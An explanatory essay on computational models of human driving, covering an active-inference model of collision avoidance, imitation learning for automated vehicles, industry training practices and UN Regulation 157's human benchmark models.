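An accumulation model of braking predicts when a driver will brake, but a driver may also swerve, or brake first and swerve later. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) combine accumulation with planning in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Like the car-following model by Wei, McDonald and colleagues, their model is based on active inference, the idea that people seek the observations they expect and prefer. Researchers have also applied active inference to drivers' responses when automation fails.

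The simulated driver always has a plan for the next 6 seconds. Every 0.2 seconds, the model goes through these steps:

1. Perception: The driver estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the angle it fills and from looming. Looming below 0.00215 radians per second has no effect.
2. Prediction: The model generates 75 possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours paths that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane, but relies on a norm less once the vehicle has started to break it.
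3. Surprise: The model calculates how much worse the current plan is likely to turn out than the best imaginable outcome, and adds this to a running total.
4. Re-planning: If the total is below 1, the driver keeps the plan and extends it by one step. Once it reaches 1, the driver looks for a completely new plan.
5. Choice: The model samples 100 plans in each of ten rounds, concentrating on the most promising ones, and picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.
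6. Movement: The driver carries out the first step of the plan. Moving the foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds, and the pressure on a pedal cannot change instantly.

The running total in the third step is the evidence accumulation:

new total = old total + λ × surprise

λ is about 1.12 millionths. If the surprise stays at 300,000 (an invented number), each step adds about 0.34, and the total passes 1 after three steps, or 0.6 seconds. The calculation of surprise comes from *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), which applied it to unexpected behaviour by other road users. Schumann and colleagues apply it to the driver's own plan, so an event that is odd but harmless adds little.

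Expected free energy, which decides between plans, has two parts:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is higher when the driver expects to see what he or she prefers, such as a clear lane at the desired speed. Epistemic value is higher when a plan is likely to provide useful information, such as a view past an obstacle. The model adds both values over the next 6 seconds.

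The researchers set the preferences as numerical penalties. Driving on a lane line or in the opposing lane costs 1,000 per step, leaving the road costs 15,000, and a collision at 10 m/s costs 10,000. Driving at the wrong speed costs:

speed penalty = (difference from desired speed)² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)

The model's penalty for standing still is 15² ÷ 0.5 = 450 per step for a driver who wants to travel at 15 m/s, and 1,250 for one who wants to travel at 25 m/s. The penalty for crossing the lane line falls between the two. Hard braking and sharp steering also carry penalties, but this difference helps explain why the model usually brakes at low speeds and swerves at high ones.

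### Where 1.4 seconds go

In one simulation, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, or 22.5 m. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The simulated driver's response takes:

- 0.6 s to perceive that the car ahead is braking
- 0.6 s for surprise to reach the boundary
- 0.2 s to move the foot to the brake

The total of 1.4 seconds is close to Green's figure for surprises, but the model has no fixed reaction time. In another simulation, with both cars at 25 m/s and a gap of 1 second, the driver perceives the braking after 0.2 seconds and 0.4 seconds later plans to brake slightly and steer around the other car. The driver then revises this plan twice, because the first version would have left the car between two lanes for some time.

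Drivers notice later that they are closing on the car ahead when the gap is longer. Using the looming formula and the model's car width of 1.72 m, the closing speed must reach about 0.6 m/s before a driver can notice it at a gap of 22.5 m. At 75 m, which is a 3-second gap at 25 m/s, it must reach about 7 m/s.

### Three emergencies compared with human data

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand to data on two kinds of emergency, using the same settings for both. An earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), reported only those two. The published version adds an intersection scenario without changing the settings.

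The researchers ran 896 simulations of the braking car at various speeds and gaps. The model's brake response times increased with the gap, much as in a meta-analysis of human experiments. The model also braked harder when the time to collision was shorter, as in the recordings analysed by Markkula and colleagues. It crashed only at the shortest gap, 0.5 seconds, for which they had no human data. They also found no human data detailed enough to check when the model braked and when it swerved.

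The second emergency was an oncoming car that veered towards the driver's lane. The human data came from a simulator study at the University of Leeds by Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), *Looking for an out*. Each participant met one of three versions, with 21 or 22 people in each:

- Steep: the car crossed the participant's lane at a sharp angle, and most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane.
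- Medium: the car came straight at the participant, and most people crashed.
- Shallow: the car only partly entered the lane, and people typically escaped towards the shoulder.

The time to collision was the same in all three versions when the car began to veer, so urgency alone cannot explain why the medium version was so much worse. Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants could not tell where the other car was going and so had no clear way to avoid it.

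The model behaved similarly. It usually escaped on the same side as people in the steep and shallow versions, and it crashed in 82.3% of the medium runs. In one medium run, the simulated driver predicted that the other car would return to its own lane, so it at first braked and steered slightly towards the shoulder. By the time it was clear that the car was not turning back, a crash was almost unavoidable.

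People took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to brake or steer after the car began to veer. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes such responses as stimulus, wait, response, because drivers delay while they are unsure how the situation will develop. The model's median times were close to the human ones overall. However, people steered earliest in the shallow version, and the model did not reproduce this clear pattern, typically steering at least half a second later than they did.

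The intersection is the best test because the researchers did not tune the model to it. The human data came from a simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues in Guelph, Canada. Participants approached a green light while another car turned right on red into their lane. In one version, the other car had been waiting at the stop line and set off when the participant was about 4 seconds away. In the other, it drove through without slowing down. Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first encounter, which left 26 people per version. They ran the model 96 times in each version.

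Both the people and the model usually avoided the car that had been waiting but often hit the one that did not stop. Their median response times generally differed by no more than 0.2 seconds. The model hit the car that did not stop slightly less often than people did, perhaps because about a tenth of the participants crashed without reacting. Those participants may have been distracted, and the model does not simulate distraction.

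However, the researchers did adjust the model for the intersection. They program only the norms that matter in each scenario, so they added the expectation that the turning car would yield. Without any norms, the model avoided nearly every crash. The result therefore supports the numerical settings, but does not show that the model could identify the applicable norm without it being programmed in.

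### Taking the model apart

To find out which parts the model needs, Schumann and colleagues tested seven simplified versions.

| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Much faster responses; no crashes with the car that did not stop, but mostly crashes in the shallow version of the oncoming car |
| Uncertainty about the other car's path | Earlier swerves; no crashes with the oncoming or turning car |
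| Traffic norms | Faster responses and hardly any crashes at the intersection; excessive caution in normal traffic |
| Looming, or only its threshold (two versions) | Braking too early at long gaps |
| Pedal limits | Braking about 0.2 s earlier |
| Epistemic value | Almost no change |

Several of these changes made the simulated driver safer and less like a human. Having it consider ten times as many plans had a similar effect, reducing the crash rate in the medium version of the oncoming-car scenario from 82.3% to 51.6%. The complete model's weaknesses help it predict human drivers, but an engineer who used it as a template would copy those weaknesses into the vehicle.

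The improvements also depend on what the other car does next. If the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane, an early swerve could have caused a crash instead of preventing one.

Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without epistemic value, their model is conceptually similar to an existing engineering method, model predictive control with uncertain beliefs about the surroundings. They also added evidence accumulation as a separate mechanism, because active inference alone does not easily produce realistic response times in a simplified model. The tests in the table are therefore better evidence for accumulation, uncertain predictions and traffic norms than for active inference itself. Epistemic value does affect the model's behaviour when something blocks the driver's view, but the comparison with human data did not cover this.

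### Could the model fail?

Active inference as a general framework is very hard to refute. If a driver swerves when the model predicts braking, a researcher can make the model fit by assuming the driver has a stronger preference for keeping up speed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about goals and irrationality applies here too.

A model with fixed settings can fail, as this one did when it steered too late in the shallow version. Schumann and colleagues list 26 essential parameters and tuned 13 of them by hand, usually trying only three or four values for each. Slightly changing most of them made little difference, while the collision penalty and λ mattered most. In the oncoming-car and intersection scenarios, slightly raising λ could improve the response times but made the predicted outcomes less accurate, so no single value was best for both.

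With one set of parameters, the model represents one driver, and its response times varied less than those of the participants. Giving the model different preferences for braking or steering might reproduce more of the human variation, but the researchers have not tested this. They would need several responses from each person to set those preferences without adjusting the model until it fits.

The model also assumes that the other vehicle will not react to what the driver does. This did not put it at a disadvantage in the simulator experiments, because a computer controlled the other cars. On a real road, an oncoming driver may wake up and swerve back, or two drivers may both dodge to the same side. The model cannot represent these interactions. The researchers also tested it with only one other vehicle at a time.

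Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, which develops driverless cars. Bontje and colleagues note that Waymo judges these cars against an accumulation-based model. The company benefits if the human driver its cars are compared with reacts slowly or crashes often. Engström, one of the four, also co-wrote the main sources of human data for the first two emergencies. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the intersection data came from a separate team. The code and simulation results are public, so other researchers can check them.

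A good fit to the rear-end data does not single out this theory either. *Kinematics-dependent brake response in naturalistic rear-end emergencies emerges from cognitive behavior model* reports that a rival model, driveBOT, reproduces the same kind of braking pattern. Experiments for which the models make different predictions would be more informative. Schumann and colleagues' model predicts, for example, that at 15 m/s drivers are more likely to brake without steering when the gap is longer, while at higher speeds they usually steer whatever the gap. If people did not behave this way, the researchers would have to change the model's preferences and check whether it still fitted the other emergencies.

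Schumann and colleagues also tried a machine-learning model, ADAPT, which learns from recordings to predict how vehicles will move. It did not reproduce human behaviour well when the oncoming car veered towards the driver's lane. They think this is probably because its training data contained few emergencies and its learning objective was too simple.

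## Can a vehicle learn to drive by imitating people?

Developers use recordings to train models such as ADAPT to predict traffic. They also use recordings to teach vehicles to drive, a method called imitation learning. For this they need to know what people did in many situations, but not why. A vehicle trained this way usually copes with ordinary traffic, but it can fail when its small errors add up, when it has learned to rely on the wrong cue, or when it meets an emergency that the recordings hardly cover.

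### From camera image to steering command

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. A car records images of the road and the driver's steering angle at the moment of each image. A neural network predicts the angle from the image, and a program then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference between the predicted angle and the driver's. After many repetitions, the network can steer by itself using new images.

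*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes a small network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University using images from a camera and a laser range finder. The network had learned from simulated pictures of roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that the network could also learn from less than five minutes of human driving, and could then drive at up to 20 mph (32 km/h).

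In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at Nvidia trained a network to steer from the raw pixels of a single front camera. The driver's steering angle was the only training signal, yet the network learned to detect useful features of the road. Engineers call such a system end-to-end because it learns the whole process from sensor input to control, whereas a modular system has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path.

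### How small errors add up

Good drivers stay near the centre of the lane, so nearly all the recordings show the road from there. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car drifts to a position that the recordings rarely show. The network is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the centre.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online*, give upper limits for the damage:

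extra mistakes with plain copying ≤ T² × ε

extra mistakes after training with corrections ≤ u × T × ε

- T is the number of steps in the drive.
- ε is the chance of a mistake at each step.
- u is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the human driver takes over afterwards.

Suppose the network makes 10 decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Over 100 steps, or 10 seconds, the limit for plain copying is 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes. With corrections and a u of 1, the limit is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The first limit squares the number of steps because a mistake can happen at any step and, in the worst case, cause mistakes at all the steps that follow. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the first limit but only doubles the second.

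A real car may do much better than the first limit. Also, ε for plain copying is the error rate in situations that the human driver got into, while for training with corrections it is the rate in situations that the network gets into, which may be harder to keep low.

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger for training with corrections:

1. A person drives, and the network learns to copy the recordings.
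2. The network drives and gets into situations of its own.
3. The person indicates the right action for each of these situations.
4. The network trains on all the data collected so far, and the process starts again from step 2.

The guarantee for DAgger adds a constant that does not grow with the length of the drive. It also depends on u being small, which is true only if a good driver could soon recover from a mistake. A good driver can correct a 20 cm drift within a second or two but cannot undo a collision.

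Letting a poorly trained network drive on a public road to collect its mistakes would be dangerous, so Nvidia used additional cameras to show its network some of them more safely. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), these cameras recorded the road as it would look if the car had shifted left or right. The researchers paired the images with steering commands that would bring the car back to the centre of the lane.

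### Copying the wrong cue

A network can also predict a driver's actions correctly for the wrong reason, a problem known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network may never brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard hidden, the network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead.

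More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the brake indicator light is on whenever the driver brakes. Additional information can even make driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That network predicted recorded driving better but drove only about half as far. It averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the counts varied widely, and it needed more than twice as many interventions.

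A network can easily come to rely on the car's past movement, because people usually go on doing what they were doing a moment ago. For the same reason, simple repetition did well in Okamoto and Tsiotras's steering test. Such a network may not start moving again after it stops, because a stopped car in the recordings usually stays stopped for a while.

One solution is to find out which inputs matter by changing them. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any selection of its inputs. They then either let it drive with different selections and compared the results, or asked an expert what to do when the selections led to different actions. In the dashboard example, a developer could switch the light on by hand and see that the human driver does not brake.

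*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that each instance has so far needed its own fix, unless developers are willing to collect repeated expert corrections, as in DAgger.

### Why recordings contain few emergencies

Most drivers avoid danger most of the time, so recordings of good driving contain very little about how to escape it. For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo on about 60 days of continuous human driving that included no real collisions. The network plans a path from a simplified overhead map of its surroundings.

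The version that only copied people could follow lanes and stop at red lights in simulation. When a car was parked at the side of the road, it hit the car in about half of the 20 test runs and sometimes got stuck behind it. When the researchers started it off-centre in its lane as it approached a bend, it did not recover in any of 20 runs.

Bansal and colleagues made several changes:

- They shifted the car by up to half a metre in some recordings, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and added a path back to the original route. Some of these artificial paths led to collisions or off the road.
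- They penalised the network during training for overlapping with other road users or leaving the road.
- They ignored the human example in a random half of the training cases, so that the penalties had more influence.
- They hid the car's past positions in half of the examples, because otherwise the network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down.

The final version hit the parked car in 10% of runs and recovered in every run that started from a shifted position. Its attempts to get around a slow car were sometimes too aggressive, and it grazed the edge of the road in two of 20 runs. It also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues judged that it could not yet fully compete with conventional motion planning.

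ChauffeurNet learned from fixed recordings with added penalties. In reinforcement learning, a vehicle tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a reward or penalty for the results. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation on data from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. In simplified form, their system maximised:

expected reward + λ × (how likely the system is to choose the human driver's actions)

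λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward covered only distance from other road users and from the edge of the road, while the recordings supplied everything else about normal driving. The researchers compared four methods, all trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings. A failure is a ten-second drive in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of cases | Failures in all cases | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
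|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest cases, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. But across all cases, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined method. Closed-loop imitation also uses training in simulation, but it is designed to make whole drives resemble human ones.

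The combined method may be safe partly because the car covers less distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress made the car cover more distance with little loss of safety. Their simulation put the method at a disadvantage because the other vehicles replayed recorded paths and could not react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, another vehicle hit the automated car, which was no longer where the human driver had been, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

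### Rules against learning in closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, a system predicts what the human driver did next, but its predictions do not move the car. In a closed-loop test, its predictions control the car, so the system has to deal with the consequences of its own errors. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. The version of ChauffeurNet trained only to copy human driving predicted human paths more accurately than the final version, but drove much worse.

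Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found the same conflict on nuPlan, a simulator that uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator gives each planner the exact positions of other road users and scores its driving from 0 to 100. The network that best predicted human paths used only the car's own movement and the centre line of the route, with no information about other road users. It scored 86 in the open-loop test but 54 in closed loop with traffic that reacted.

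The Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from 2000, scored 77 in closed loop and beat every learned planner in the comparison. Dauner and colleagues then built an improved version called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 plans, simulates each for four seconds and chooses the best. If it expects a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92, and a version with a learned addition for long-range prediction won the 2023 nuPlan competition.

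The comparison favoured these planners in two ways. PDM-Closed chose its plans with a formula that closely resembled the nuPlan score. The simulated traffic also used the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that this may give an unfair advantage to a planner with similar assumptions. The traffic model cannot be the whole explanation, since PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

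Learned planners have since caught up. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, lists newer results for the same set of nuPlan scenarios:

| Planner | Method | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, best learned planner in the 2023 comparison | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 90 | 83 |
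| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91 | 91 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, then adjusted by rules | 94 | 93 |

The combination of learning and rules scores highest, but only by about a point. Its lead is larger on scenarios that researchers chose because PDM-Closed performed poorly on them, at 82 to 75 when the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle.

These planners all receive perfect information. Look also tested planners on HUGSIM, which generates realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars, some of which steer straight at the vehicle. UniAD, an end-to-end model, scored 32.0 out of 100. Look then replaced only UniAD's planner with each of 16 conventional ones, which relied on UniAD's imperfect object detection. Nine scored higher, seven scored lower, and the best reached 41.8. UniAD's own planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared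 with 13 for the best conventional planner.

Poor perception therefore does not explain all of UniAD's crashes. But WA-JEPA, a learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result does not show that rules beat learning in general. None of these systems performed well on the most difficult scenarios, where the best conventional planner scored 13.0 and WA-JEPA scored 13.6.

### More data and general knowledge

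If imitation fails because the recordings lack certain situations, collecting more of them may help. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, found that failures in closed-loop tests follow a power law as the computing effort for training increases:

failures = c × (computing effort)^(−b)

If b is 0.1 (an invented number), ten times as much computing removes about 21% of the failures, and halving the failures takes about 1,000 times as much computing. Steady progress can therefore become very expensive.

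The report also found that better open-loop predictions went together with better closed-loop driving, unlike in the nuPlan comparison. A likely reason is that the report compared larger and smaller versions of one model, whereas Dauner and colleagues compared quite different methods. Open-loop tests may be more useful for judging whether a larger version of a model is better than for choosing between methods.

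Adding more data may also stop helping at some point. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the gains from behaviour cloning levelled off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. However, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study by Naumann and colleagues in which end-to-end driving kept improving with more data, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The models and simulators differ, so the plateau may not apply to imitation learning in general.

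Another way to prepare for rare situations is to use knowledge from outside driving. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces actions. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) describes a model that turns camera video and written route instructions into a series of points for the car to drive through, and can also explain its decisions in words. *DriveVLA-W0* trains a model of this type to predict future camera images as well as actions, because the actions alone provide little information to learn from. With this training, the model benefited more from additional data.

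Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that looks only for free space might drive past. Waymo trained part of its current system using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. That part can recognise the fire and suggest turning around or taking another route.

### How realistic are the simulated drivers?

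The quality of a closed-loop test depends on the quality of its traffic, so developers also use imitation learning to create other road users, known as simulated agents. Many compare their agents in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which supplies recorded scenes. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model must produce 32 different 8-second continuations of each scene, with up to 128 road users.

The score measures how likely the recorded human behaviour was according to the simulation, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes. Suppose a recorded car was travelling at 12 m/s at a certain moment, and in 8 of the 32 versions it has about that speed (invented numbers). The likelihood for speed is then roughly 8 ÷ 32, or 0.25. The challenge combines such values into a weighted average between 0 and 1. They cover three groups of features:

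- movement, such as speed, acceleration and turning
- interaction, which includes collisions, time to collision and distance to the nearest object
- the road, which includes leaving it and, since 2025, running red lights, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025)

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists scores of 0.7855 for SMART-R1, a model refined with reinforcement learning, and 0.7145 for the paper's own model, CNeVA. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), a conventional simulator with hand-written rules scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test. The versions differ slightly, but the gap between simple rules and the best learned models seems modest.

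A model that imitates human driving can outscore one that drives better. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves and learn from rewards. They scored 0.68 without human data and 0.725 with a little, and adding more made hardly any difference. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, although it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. The score gives collisions extra weight, but a model can make up for them by matching human speed and acceleration more closely.

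The score also leaves out some things that matter for safety tests. Eight seconds may be too short to show how a traffic jam forms or how a driver loses patience, and the score does not measure how people would respond to vehicles that drive in unfamiliar ways. Testers may also want to make a particular driver aggressive or inattentive, which CNeVA allows but most of the highest-scoring models do not.

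Developers can also use the score as the training reward, as *RLFTSim* (2026) does. This may make the traffic more realistic, but it also makes the score less useful as independent evidence, because the model may improve the features the score measures and neglect others.

### What the companies train on

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe a shift in the industry from modular systems with hand-written rules to end-to-end learning. Several manufacturers planned to sell end-to-end systems that a driver must supervise from 2026 onwards. The leading developers describe their training as follows:

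- Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers. It now has far more data from its own driverless cars. It also uses reinforcement learning in simulation, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the rare situations it practises include some generated with Google DeepMind's Genie 3 model.
- Tesla relies most openly on imitation. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, states that its network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's cars supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which the company selects examples. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, reports that part of the newest version also learned from millions of internet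 videos.
- Wayve, a British company, supplies carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its head, Alex Kendall, describes training one large model that can adapt quickly to different vehicles and uses.
- Nvidia, which supplies chips and driving models, is working with Uber to collect millions of hours of robotaxi driving for training, as TTNews reports.

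Tesla's system is at Level 2, so a person supervises it at all times. Tesla reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. These rates reflect the system and its supervisor together, so they don't show how well imitation works without supervision. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not account for weather, traffic density or time of day, all of which may affect when people switch the system on.

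Tesla claims 25 times fewer critical interventions by drivers for the version of FSD released in November 2026. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not say what it compared the new version with.

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, so their safety record does not depend on someone in the driver's seat correcting mistakes. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that the cars had driven more than 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. Over that distance, they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on crash severity.

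Imitation is only partly responsible for this. A separate program in the car checks every path that the learned model proposes. Another program, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives and uses them for training, so the vehicle does not simply copy its own mistakes. This process resembles DAgger, with software in place of the human expert.

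Waymo's crash record does not show how much each part contributes, because all the parts were in use together. The best available indication comes from a simulation in which Lu and colleagues left out one part at a time. Their system failed more than twice as often in the hardest cases without the reward. Without the human recordings, it failed about twice as often across all cases, swerved more, and braked and accelerated more abruptly.

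## Which human driver should an automated vehicle resemble?

A developer who trains a vehicle on human driving has to decide whose driving to copy, and a regulator who compares the vehicle with a human driver has to choose a driver for the comparison. The typical driver does what most people on the road do, which may include slightly exceeding the speed limit. A careful and competent driver obeys the law, watches for hazards and has the skill to deal with them. Crash statistics describe neither driver, because they average over everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or texting.

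An automated vehicle has to predict typical drivers, since it will mostly meet them. It does not follow that it should drive like one.

### What a vehicle gains by driving like a person

The main argument for human-like driving is that other people can anticipate it. In a merge, the driver already in the lane watches how the other car moves before deciding whether to make room. If an automated vehicle slows beside a gap that almost any driver would take, the driver in the lane may think it is giving way and close the gap. Passengers may also find human-like driving more comfortable. In Nissan's tests, the professional drivers objected to a car that braked, coasted and braked again.

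A very cautious vehicle could also brake unexpectedly and be hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It found that, per mile, other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars in the same areas. Unexpected braking may still cause some of these crashes, but not enough to raise the rate above that of human-driven cars. The study counted only crashes, so it cannot show whether people who follow a Waymo car leave a longer gap or lose patience and overtake.

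Passengers do not necessarily want a car that drives as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) let people experience several driving styles in a simulator, including their own. Participants tended to choose the style they thought was their own, but that style tended to be more defensive than their real driving. Customers who say they want a car that drives like them may therefore dislike one that does. Preferences also varied with the traffic situation, so one setting for the whole trip may not suit anybody.

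These arguments mostly concern the manner of driving, such as smooth braking and clear signs of what the car will do next. A developer can copy that manner and still choose larger safety margins. For example, a controller can follow the smooth human braking curve that Goodrich and colleagues recorded but settle at a headway of 2 seconds instead of 0.7. Manner and margins are not entirely separate, since a long gap in dense traffic encourages other drivers to cut in, but few people would find such a car hard to predict.

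### Speeding and rolling stops

Some human habits are both predictable and illegal. Many American drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction looks empty. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a test version of its driving system could do the same at all-way stops, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to Tesla's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the car did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

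A full stop gives an automated car more time to detect a cyclist it missed at first, whereas a car rolling through at 5.6 mph moves 2.5 m further into the junction every second. Rolling stops are defended as harmless at an empty junction, but a junction where the car has detected nobody may not be empty. The rule requiring a full stop is therefore most useful when the car's perception has failed.

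Speeding is harder to judge because a vehicle that obeys the limit may be slower than most of the traffic. Suppose the limit is 30 m/s (108 km/h) and most people drive at 33 m/s. An automated vehicle that copies them saves about a minute over 20 km, but if it can brake at 7.6 m/s², its braking distance increases from 59 to 72 m. If it keeps to the limit, the other cars gain on it at 3 m/s and have to overtake, which also creates some danger. That danger is a good reason to keep out of the overtaking lane but a weak reason to break the law, particularly since each additional vehicle that obeys the limit makes obeying it less unusual.

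The law also treats supervised and driverless cars differently. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, allows for systems that may not fully comply with traffic rules, because the rules are complex and vary between countries. The driver makes up for this by staying involved, and remains responsible (EUR-Lex). This allowance is for systems that cannot follow every rule, and does not justify breaking a rule that the system knows. Nobody supervises a car at Level 4, and in California driverless cars can now get traffic citations, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026).

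The dispute is current in Europe, where member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's supervised driving system. The *Q&A* (2026) on the subject from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, includes a picture labelled as the system exceeding a speed limit. One picture does not show how often this happens, but it raises a question about Tesla's stated aim of imitating "high quality and safe driving", since a network that learns from good drivers may also learn their usual speeds.

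### Two model drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulators who want vehicles to match a careful and competent driver have to define what such a driver can do. UN Regulation 157 attempts this for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). A later amendment raised the top speed for these systems to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

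The original regulation's rule for cut-ins, reproduced on the legal website Lexploria, applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, among other conditions. Where the regulation has no specific rule, the system must reduce the risk at least as far as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes two computer models that the amended regulation includes as guidance on what this driver could do. Assessors can use them for a cut-in, for a car ahead that brakes, and for a cut-out, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle. If the modelled driver avoids a crash, that crash counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too. If the modelled driver crashes, the system only has to make the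 crash less severe. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

Performance model 1 has a fixed delay. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The driver notices nothing until the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver can brake.
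4. The driver brakes once the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
5. The braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and then stays constant.

Suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s when the other car leaves the wandering zone. The gap then shrinks by:

- 11.5 m during the delay (1.15 s × 10 m/s)
- 5.5 m while the braking builds up, which also reduces the closing speed to 7.7 m/s
- 3.9 m at full braking (7.7² ÷ (2 × 7.6))

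The total is about 21 m. If the gap was shorter than that when the modelled driver began to perceive the cut-in, the driver hits the other car and the crash counts as unpreventable. If the gap was 30 m, the driver matches the other car's speed with about 9 m left, and an automated system that crashed would have done worse than the model.

The limit rises quickly with the closing speed:

| Closing speed | Gap lost during the delay | Gap lost while braking | Shortest preventable gap |
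|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 3.0 m | 8.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.5 m | 9.5 m | 21.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 23.0 m | 32.2 m | 55.2 m |

The limit also depends on how quickly the modelled driver reacts. A slower driver raises the limit, which makes the test easier to pass because crashes at longer gaps are excused. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 1 m to the limit. With a total delay of 1.5 seconds, Green's figure for surprises, the limit would be 24.5 m instead of 21 m.

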